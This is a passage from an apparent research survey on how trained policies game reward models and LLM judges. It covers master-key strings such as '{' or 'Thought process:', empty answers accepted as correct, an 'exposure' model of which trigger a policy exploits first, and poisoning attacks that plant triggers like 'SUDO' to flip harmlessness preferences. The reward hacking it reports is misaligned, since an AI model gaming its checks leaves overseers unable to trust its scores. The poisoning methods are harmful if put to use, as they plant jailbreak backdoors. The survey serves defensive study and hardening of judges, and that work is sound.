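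In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to maths and general knowledge questions. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The phrase works like a trigger that lowers the score, and a policy could get higher scores by never expressing uncertainty.

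The same study shows how unplanted triggers can arise from attempts to remove them. An older model in the test scored long correct answers higher than short ones, as many reward models do. Several newer models scored short correct answers higher, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to stop the models from favouring length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

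Their repair works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes from a text. They average the last layer's activations over answers with the unwanted feature, subtract the average over answers without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every new answer before the model computes its score:

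h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position with little loss of accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles, which a single direction doesn't capture.

Three papers from 2026 also study such biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats bold text as another feature that reward models can favour. *BiasReducer* built a test from 1,000 real pairs in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting. *RewardExplainer* automated the search for such features. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, it produced six candidates, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

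These features are weaker than master keys, because they only shift the score of an answer that still has content.

### Training a policy to find the weakness

The tests of phrases and formats need someone to guess the feature first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find weaknesses without such a guess. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x was

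r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y)

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is a second reward model, and λ is a weight of about ten. The policy earned this only if r₁ scored the response above the average ordinary response to the same prompt. A response that one model scores well and another scores very badly is probably poor, so the second model stands in for human judgement.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best reward models of the time and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward could reward text without punctuation. Human annotators compared 50 responses from each attack with ordinary ones. The reward model scored the attack response higher, while the annotators thought it worse, in 100% of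 the pairs for Skywork, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and 79% for Nemotron-4.

Responses that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. All three models were clean as far as anyone knows, even though an exploit that works on one model but not on its close relatives looks like the work of an attacker. The method may also miss weaknesses that many models share, because the policy has no incentive to produce text that both reward models overrate.

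Bukharin and colleagues also used the attack responses as training data. They added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an attack response as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. A policy trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained in the usual way. The reward model's score on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.29 to 83.99. The process used three times the computing power of ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 attack responses made the final policy worse, possibly because the responses were too alike.

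### Testing a judge's own continuations

*AdvJudge-Zero* applies a broader search to LLM judges. It has the judge's own model continue a question as if writing a solution, collects short, high-probability continuations, and submits each one to the judge as the whole answer. Because these strings are probable, a policy could plausibly write them in training. Strings from gradient-based attacks are usually far too improbable for that.

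The search covered six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on each of four test sets, for 24 pairs in total. In 22 of these pairs, at least one string fooled the judge on over 90% of the questions. The two exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K (69.3%) and Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR (79.5%).

Those figures count a success whenever at least one string fools the judge, even if the judge resists hundreds of others. Individually, the strings had a median FPR of 30.3%, and a tenth of them exceeded 80.7%. Even the median overstates how easily arbitrary text fools a judge, because the search kept only strings that had already worked at least once.

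### Why long lists of strings give high rates

Suppose that each of K strings fools a judge on a share p of the questions, and that success with one string is independent of success with the others. The share of questions on which at least one string works is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a judge independently accepts each of ten strings with 5% probability, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 45 such strings, the chance passes 90%. A judge that rejects each string 95% of the time can therefore look very easy to fool if the list is long enough.

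In practice, strings overlap in the questions they work on. Ten strings that each work on 5% of questions would have a combined rate of 5% if they all worked on the same questions, and 50% if they never overlapped. *AdvJudge-Zero* gives combined rates for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, starting with the strings that had worked on the most questions during the search. The first string alone fools the judge on 32.7% of the questions, the first ten on 61.5%, the first 70 on 71.0% and all 936 on 99.85%. Ten independent strings at 32.7% each would have reached 98%, so the leading strings overlap a great deal.

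The ten strings that Zhao and colleagues chose by hand reach 68.0% on the same judge and test set, slightly more than the first ten from the search. So for this pair, the search did better because it had more strings, not because its best ones were stronger. A different ten of the 936 might do better, and nobody has published the same breakdown for the other judges.

A policy can collect 99.85% of the reward from such a list only if it learns which string works on which question. The combined rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many questions can be exploited.

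Repeating the search gives a rough estimate of how many triggers exist. A second search, with a different random choice of 50 MATH questions, found 705 strings for Qwen2.5-7B, of which 269 were not among the 710 from the first search. For Llama-3.2-3B, it found 5,861 strings, of which 3,686 were not among the 5,442 from the first search. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two catches by multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals in both. The same calculation gives about 1,150 strings for Qwen2.5-7B and 14,700 for Llama-3.2-3B. The true totals are probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every string is equally easy to find, while easier strings are more likely to turn up in both searches. Many of these strings may have worked on only one or two questions, so they may not all be master keys.

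### Adding strings to wrong answers

All these rates come from replacement tests, in which the string is the entire answer. *AdvJudge-Zero* also ran an append test. It took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a sentence such as "Therefore, ... .", and added a string at the end. Without the string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers. The table compares the two tests for five of the general-purpose judges. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which at least one string worked, averaged over the four test sets.

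| Judge | Replacement, ten hand-picked strings | Replacement, strings from the search | Append, strings from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.2 | 90.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.4 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.8 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 94.6 | 3.5 |

Leaving a wrong answer in view evidently makes most judges more likely to output NO. The exception is Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama 3 and has an append rate of 58.1%. Master-RM-7B accepted none of the wrong answers. The append rates combine results over hundreds of strings, so a typical string must do much worse.

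Unlike the sticker on the stop sign, these strings lose much of their effect when the original content stays in place. But the test was fairly easy for the judges, because an answer taken from another question is often absurd. A page of nearly correct working might be harder to reject, with or without a string at the end.

### Formatting debris and ordinary text

The strings fool different judges for different reasons. *AdvJudge-Zero* took strings found on other model families and filtered out any that contained a special formatting symbol, a speaker label, a word such as "answer", or a verdict. For Omni-Judge, the replacement rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Nearly all the strings that fooled it had looked like pieces of a chat transcript or the grading prompt, and a developer can strip out such text before the answer reaches the judge.

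For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word followed by a comma fooled this judge on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the test set. Cleaning the input did not help either, and no filter could remove such strings without damaging real solutions. The judge still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the fault.

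A search can also miss triggers. When *AdvJudge-Zero* generated strings from Omni-Judge itself, 491 of the 526 that got a YES contained the correct answer to one of the test questions. The other 35 were real exploits, but each worked on only one question. The strings that most often fool Omni-Judge came from other models, so someone who searched only Omni-Judge would have thought it was barely vulnerable.

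### Transfer to a model that gives scores

*AdvJudge-Zero* also tried strings from Llama-3.2-3B on LMUnit-70B, a reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The test used answers that RewardBench lists as the worse of a pair. Without any string, LMUnit-70B gave 37.7% of these answers a score of 4 or more. With the best string of each length, the reported share averages 80.9%.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. The appendix defines each rate as a share of 100 responses, so each should be a whole-number percentage, but most aren't. All six rates match 20 divided by the number of strings of that length. For example, the rate is 74.1% for the length with 27 strings and 64.5% for the length with 31. The rates may measure something other than what the appendix describes. The average score also rose from 2.68 to 4.16, which suggests that strings from a YES-or-NO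 judge can raise numerical scores. The test used only one target, from the same model family, so it can't show how general the effect is.

### Hardening a judge

*AdvJudge-Zero* also used the strings from its search to repair the judges. It fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers labeled YES, and the rest were strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions, all labeled NO. For Qwen3-30B, the rate on strings from other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The protection was less complete on a set of 3,954 strings from the repeated search, where the rate was 10.3%.

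The same training method failed for Omni-Judge. It removed every false positive on the strings in the training data, but the false positive rate on strings from other families went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Most of the training strings were of only two types. *AdvJudge-Zero* then sorted the strings into nine types and gave each type equal weight, which brought the rate down to 10.0%. Training on ten strings spread over the types gave 4.0%, while training on the ten that had worked on the most questions gave 98.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and fifty strings spread over the types gave 99.9%, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They suggest that training on varied strings helps more than training on the strongest ones.

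### What a policy did with these judges

The last test in *AdvJudge-Zero* trained a policy without giving it any strings. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which trained on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Training used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ten runs used the original judge and ten used the hardened one, and each run produced 8,000 responses. *AdvJudge-Zero* counts a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepts 200 or more of its responses.

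| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average false positives per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives per run, GSM8K | 86 | 17 |

Hardening clearly helped here, although responses still shrank to under 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge. The runs also varied widely. With the original judge on GSM8K, one run had 5,629 false positives and another had 25. In three MATH runs with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, the original judge made between 96 and 191 false positives. None of these three runs counts as a collapse, but the policy still received some reward for wrong answers.

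The policies rarely used the kinds of string the search had found. Of the 13,190 false positives with the original judge, 88% were completely empty responses. Hardening also reduced the number of these from 11,594 to 74.

For two other judges, the rates from a search were a poor guide to what happened in training. Omni-Judge had some of the highest rates of any specialised judge, but no policy exploited it, because the small policy never produced the chat-transcript fragments that it wrongly accepts. General-Verifier appeared nearly immune, with at most 3.8% of questions in any test set vulnerable to any string, but all five training runs with it collapsed. When the policy's solution stopped before the answer, General-Verifier generated an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted it.

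The low rates for General-Verifier also seem inconsistent with earlier results. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports that none of the ten hand-picked strings fooled General-Verifier on any AIME problem, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of them. The search may have missed this weakness because it reads a judge's verdict from the first few tokens of output, while General-Verifier is prompted to reason before deciding. Neither study examines this explanation.

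## Which accidental triggers a trained policy exploits

A policy earns reward only for text it writes, so a judge with hundreds of triggers can still train a policy safely if the policy never produces one. This happened with Omni-Judge in *AdvJudge-Zero*. To predict which trigger a policy will exploit, a developer needs to know both what the policy tends to write and what the judge accepts.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

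Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, wanted to grade maths answers more accurately than fixed rules can. The rule-based programs they tested almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones. The researchers therefore had an LLM judge check every response the program rejected. This does not protect against master keys, because the program rejects an empty answer and the judge then grades it.

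Their judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. Huang and colleagues collected its gradings, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. The original judge accepted 49% of the correct answers that the program missed, and the fine-tuned judge accepted 62%. The share of accepted answers that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%.

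Huang and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and no KL penalty. In every step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 questions. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded responses to 1,000 of the training questions to check whether the judge's rewards were warranted.

The rewards and GPT-4o's grades stayed close throughout training with the original judge, but for only about 450 steps with the fine-tuned one. Then the rewards jumped, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy on maths benchmarks collapsed. That policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original judge and 55.0% for one trained with the program alone. The fine-tuned judge failed in the same way after about 400 steps on a second maths collection and after about 200 on a set of general science questions.

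Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long run of random characters. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the response was "{". The judge wrote that the response was a set containing 0.3 and that such a set is equivalent to the number, and accepted it. The judge had supplied the missing answer, much as General-Verifier did when it completed unfinished solutions.

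### Testing thirteen patterns

Nobody had shown the policy these strings. Huang and colleagues expanded the two exploits into a list of thirteen patterns for testing judges directly. The additions include claims that the answer is correct, instructions to the grader, fake system messages and the word "correct" repeated twenty times. For each of 471 maths problems, they drew one string at random from each pattern. The table gives false-positive rates in percent for some of the judges. The average covers all thirteen patterns.

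| Judge | Average | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Claims of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 20.8 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned) | 18.8 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (original) | 12.3 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0 | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| General-Verifier | 7.7 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
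| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

During training, the policy used gibberish only against the fine-tuned judge, even though the original judge accepted it about twice as often. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge and warn that a stronger one might succeed.

Fine-tuning may also not be the only cause of the collapse, because the two judges had different prompts. The original judge's prompt left out the question and told it to reject nonsensical answers, while the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question but not that instruction. Prompts probably also help explain why Qwen2.5-72B looks so safe here, at 1.2%, when it accepted 66.8% of the empty answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

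xVerify-3B-Ia is a judge that outputs its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this type discriminative. They trained a policy with it for 550 steps, and the average reward never differed from GPT-4o's grade by more than 0.004. They think that written reasoning gives an exploit more text to influence, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features. The first explanation can't be sufficient, because the general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also gave bare verdicts, and several of them accepted most empty answers. xVerify's training is a likelier cause of its resistance, though this was a single run.

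### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues propose that a policy first exploits whichever trigger earns it the most rewards at the start of training. This depends on the judge's FPR for a pattern and on the pattern's propensity, which is its share of the starting policy's responses. The product of the two is the pattern's exposure. If the policy writes N responses in each step, the pattern earns on average

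N × propensity × FPR

rewards per step. N was 256 in their experiments, and they usually quote exposure with this factor included, so an exposure of 2 means two rewarded responses per step.

Suppose a policy outputs "True" for 4% of its responses, and the judge accepts it half the time. The policy also outputs "Thought process:" for 1% of its responses, and the judge accepts that 90% of the time. The exposures are

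"True": 256 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 5.1

"Thought process:": 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3

Based on exposure, we would expect the policy to exploit "True" before "Thought process:", because it initially earns more than twice as many rewards from "True". A test of the judge alone would instead rank "Thought process:" as the more dangerous trigger.

### Raising propensity on purpose

Lyu and colleagues tested this with fourteen patterns, the thirteen from Huang and colleagues plus reasoning openers such as "Thought process:". Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses to maths problems. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the patterns' combined exposure would be below 0.03.

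They therefore raised the propensity themselves by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with about a quarter replaced by short strings from the fourteen patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They made three such policies and gave each group a different share each time, so a pattern that was rare in one policy was common in another.

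Lyu and colleagues did not change any of the seven judges that graded the policies in training. All the triggers were therefore accidental faults that the judges already had, although the policy's habit of trying them was planted. Before each run, the researchers measured the judge's false-positive rate for each string on 471 problems and the policy's propensity from 4,000 responses. They then recorded which pattern had the highest exposure.

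Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy wrote 200 test answers. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by five percentage points and stayed there at the next test.

### The main runs

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of FPR and propensity. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither.

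FPR is more useful than these counts suggest for predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scored higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for FPR and 0.847 for propensity. It was 0.379 for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tests only the judge can therefore still predict fairly well which patterns a policy will exploit, provided the test includes master keys.

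Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Above that level, the onset came sooner as exposure rose, at approximately

step = 281 / exposure^1.03

By this formula, the policy in the example would begin exploiting "True" at around step 52 and "Thought process:", on its own, at around step 119. The actual onset may fall anywhere from about half to twice the predicted step. In the main runs, the policy had received between 234 and 804 rewards for each pattern before it began exploiting that pattern. If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, that would explain why doubling the exposure halves the time to onset.

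The 12 successes are not fully independent, because all these runs started from the same three fine-tuned policies. The evidence that a higher propensity causes exploitation is also weaker than the design might suggest. With the main judges, patterns took off in 7 of 112 cases at the highest share, 2 of 112 at the middle share and none at the lowest, but a test of this trend gave a p-value of 0.056.

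The runs also offer a simpler explanation than a weak policy for the original judge's apparent safety, the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left. Their test averaged over several empty symbols, which made the original and fine-tuned judges look similar, at 23.6% and 29.5%. For the exact string "{", Lyu and colleagues measured 13% for the original and 63% for the fine-tuned judge. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only run in which any pattern's exposure against the original exceeded 1.92. However, Lyu and colleagues kept the two different prompts, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from fine-tuning.

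### Two newer judges

One of the seven judges was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 2026 model that often accepts "{" but almost no other master key. A policy that often outputs such a trigger needs only that one to exploit a judge. Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation by the policy whose fine-tuning data contained only 0.3% braces, and they found none.

They did not train against Qwen3.8-27B, which rejects nearly all of the strings, because its exposures were too low. Even a policy that answered "Thought process:" 4.4% of the time would earn only 0.17 rewards per step, about a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation. The figure covers fourteen known strings, so it can't rule out an exploit that nobody has listed.

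### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues split their problems into a hard set, which the original policy solved 16.6% of the time, and an easy set, which it solved 76.1% of the time. They ran twelve pairs of runs with the same judge and starting policy, using hard problems for one run in each pair and easy problems for the other. The policy exploited a pattern in seven of the hard runs but none of the easy ones, even though some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

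The judges were equally easy to fool on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the pattern responses in each. What differed was the value of a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces the response. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, an accepted response has an advantage of

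√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If "{" is the only one of the eight responses that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five correct solutions, that advantage drops to about 0.5. Early in training, the judges with exploitable triggers accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard set.

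A rejected exploit also has a cost, because its advantage is negative. Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the judge accepts a trigger half the time and ordinary attempts succeed at a rate q of 0.20, the trigger's value is 0.75 and training reinforces the pattern. On an easier problem with q at 0.64, the value is −0.29 and training discourages the pattern, because ordinary attempts succeed more often than the trigger does. Scoring patterns by this value multiplied by propensity also correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 runs. The score separated exploited patterns from the rest slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), mainly because it was low for patterns on easy problems.

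The two sets also contained problems from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source. But the arithmetic supports difficulty as the cause, and that explanation fits results from other studies. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, half the MATH runs with a 0.5B policy collapsed, while none of the three with a 7B policy did. The same problems are much easier for the larger model.

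### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues tested automatic rejection, which a developer might try after finding a master key. They repeated four of the hard runs with one pattern blocked, and all four policies still found an exploit.

In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest FPR did not change which pattern the policy exploited. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first led it to exploit a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs. Blocking the string with the highest FPR in a test of the judge could therefore achieve nothing, and blocking the one that a policy exploited may delay exploitation only briefly.

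Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the message had almost no advantage over an ordinary response, and the policy never adopted it.

### Two patterns at a time

Replacing a quarter of the fine-tuning data with exploits is unrealistic, so Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned policies on data containing only two exploit patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows the first run.

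| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, step 60 |
| Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, step 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six runs. FPR alone was wrong in the four runs of the first two pairs, and propensity alone was wrong in the two runs of the last. Exploitation always began in the first half of the predicted range. These tests favoured exposure somewhat, since Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest. They dropped another pair because the measurements left it unclear which pattern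 was ahead. The results therefore support using exposure when one pattern is clearly ahead, but close cases were not tested.

A policy may later switch from the pattern it exploits first to another. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. "Thought process:" overtook "{" in both runs with that pair. Once most responses to a problem use "{", the group's average reward is close to the judge's acceptance rate for "{", so only something that the judge accepts more often can score above average. Propensity matters most at the start, but FPR matters more later if the policy still occasionally produces the other pattern.

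This makes it risky to infer from a finished run which triggers the policy exploited during training. Zhao and colleagues' policy ended up answering almost everything with "Thought Process:", but it may have exploited a different trigger first.

### Exploits that arose without seeding

Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policies never exploited a judge. Three of these policies trained for 300 steps against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which seeded policies exploited every time on hard problems. Another unseeded run, against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, produced only five pattern responses out of 76,800. However, policies in other studies found exploits without seeding.

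| Study | Policy | Judge | Responses in training | Exploitation without seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76,800 per run | 0 of 3 runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | About 120,000 | The one reported run |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | About 3.7 million before onset | After about 450 steps |
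| *AdvJudge-Zero* | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B | 8,000 per run | 5 of 10 MATH runs |

A KL penalty can't have protected the unseeded policies, because Lyu and colleagues didn't use one. Huang and colleagues didn't use one either, and Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed despite a small penalty.

A stronger penalty can help when a policy is able to find an exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policies filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell. The 1.5B policy's accuracy dropped from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization, which penalises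 large gradients to steer training away from solutions where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. These 1.5B results each come from one run. A 0.5B policy, averaged over three runs, finished at 20.7% accuracy without a penalty and only 24.2% with the KL penalty.

Run length explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues' policy generated about 48 times as many responses before exploitation began as an unseeded policy of Lyu and colleagues generated in its whole run. At an exposure of 0.03, the formula puts onset at more than 10,000 steps. That is far outside the range of the data behind the formula, but it suggests that 300 steps were unlikely to be enough. Run length can't explain the whole difference, though, because policies in *AdvJudge-Zero* collapsed within 8,000 responses.

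The starting policies probably also differed in how readily they produced triggers. Most of the false positives in *AdvJudge-Zero* were empty responses from a very small model, which may often fail to write anything useful. Zhao and colleagues' policy only had to stop after an opening phrase that commonly begins a real solution. Ackermann and colleagues asked their policies to put answers between tags, so stray tags and brackets were already close to the policies' normal output. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues had just fine-tuned their three unseeded policies on 2,000 finished, correct solutions, which would tend to make unfinished or empty answers even rarer.

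Task difficulty may also make a policy more likely to exploit a trigger. The 0.5B policy that Ackermann and colleagues trained started with an accuracy of 3.0%, so it could rarely earn rewards by answering correctly. Fine-tuning data could also unintentionally make exploitation more likely. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which reward hacking returned during reinforcement learning, even though examples of it made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data.

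The unseeded runs are therefore consistent with the exposure account, but they don't confirm it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report how often their starting policies produced the strings that later became dominant. Someone could test the account by sampling those policies before training, calculating each string's exposure, and checking whether the string with the highest exposure is the first to rise sharply in frequency.

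### Exploits that develop during training

Exposure can only cover patterns that the policy already produces and that someone has thought to count. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that seems to have developed gradually. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. A program checks the exact details of the agent's actions, and an LLM judge compares free text, such as messages, with a reference answer.

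When Froger and colleagues used this system to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to put code in its final message. In one example, it had to say which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that contained convoluted conditional statements about attendees and counts but no name. The code became more complex as training went on, so messages sampled from the agent before training might not have contained anything like the final version.

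Adding a second, task-independent check on the style of the message stopped the exploit. The repaired system agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 agent runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct.

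## How planted triggers in reward models compare

As far as anyone knows, every trigger described so far arose in ordinary training. Other researchers have planted triggers in reward models. The origin of those triggers is certain, so studying them can show whether planted triggers behave differently from unplanted ones.

### A dishonest annotator

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an RLHF annotator who wants a chatbot to obey harmful requests. The annotator writes a harmful prompt, adds the word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. If t is the trigger, the attacker wants the reward model to score responses to a question q like this:

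r(q, safe) > r(q, harmful)

r(q + t, safe) < r(q + t, harmful)

The planted trigger "SUDO" is part of the question, whereas a master key is the whole answer. "SUDO" also reverses the reward model's ranking of two responses instead of raising the score of one.

Rando and Tramèr poisoned a public Anthropic dataset of human judgements about harmlessness and used it to train reward models based on Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred.

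| Poisoned share of the data | 7B, no trigger | 7B, "SUDO" | 13B, no trigger | 13B, "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The smallest attack used 212 poisoned examples. Accuracy without the trigger stayed about the same at every level of poisoning, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the attack. At 10% poisoning, the 7B model's accuracy was 27.2% with the trigger word "SUDO". It would have been 25.9% if the word had reversed all the model's preferences, so the reversal was nearly complete. "SUDO" had no effect on the clean models. Six other trigger strings worked about as well, including "$", "?????" and "BeHarmfulNow".

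### From the reward model to the policy

Poisoning the reward model was much easier than changing the policy trained with it. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data before the policy obeyed harmful requests that ended in "SUDO". Poisoning 3% was enough when they trained the policy for twice as long or when they poisoned only prompts about murder. In the second case, the policy rarely obeyed harmful requests on other topics.

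*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this step even harder. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 5% of the preference data alone had almost no effect on the policy. Poisoning only the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model learns from before reinforcement learning, also had little effect, because later training with a clean reward model suppressed the backdoor. The two attacks worked when combined, except on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. In the combined attack, the fine-tuning data needed only about 90 poisoned examples out of 4,500 refusals.

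The two studies differ on whether poisoned preference data is enough. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the fine-tuning data in their main experiments, but say the attack works without that step. The studies used different models and training settings, and neither explains the difference.

A policy can also acquire a backdoor when there is no learned reward model, so a backdoor in a policy doesn't prove that someone poisoned its reward model. Sanderson and colleagues argue that training with rule-based rewards is essentially robust to preference poisoning, because it uses no preference labels. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in the RLVR training set can still plant a trigger that makes the policy ignore its safety training.

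### Judges that reward a secret word

In *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is part of the answer, which makes it a closer match for a master key. The attacker controls a chatbot and wants an LLM judge to overrate it. The attacker first trains the chatbot to put a trigger in every response, then poisons the judge's training data so that the judge gives top marks to responses containing the trigger.

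Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge that scores responses from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples. They tried a rare word ("cf"), a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers, and varied how much of the training data the attacker controls. With minimal access, the attacker can add the trigger to examples that already have top marks but can't change any marks. With partial access, the attacker can also change the marks on a random set of examples. With full access, the attacker also chooses the examples, and picks ones that did not have top marks. The table shows the average score for responses to 80 prompts before and after the poisoning.

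| Attacker's access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
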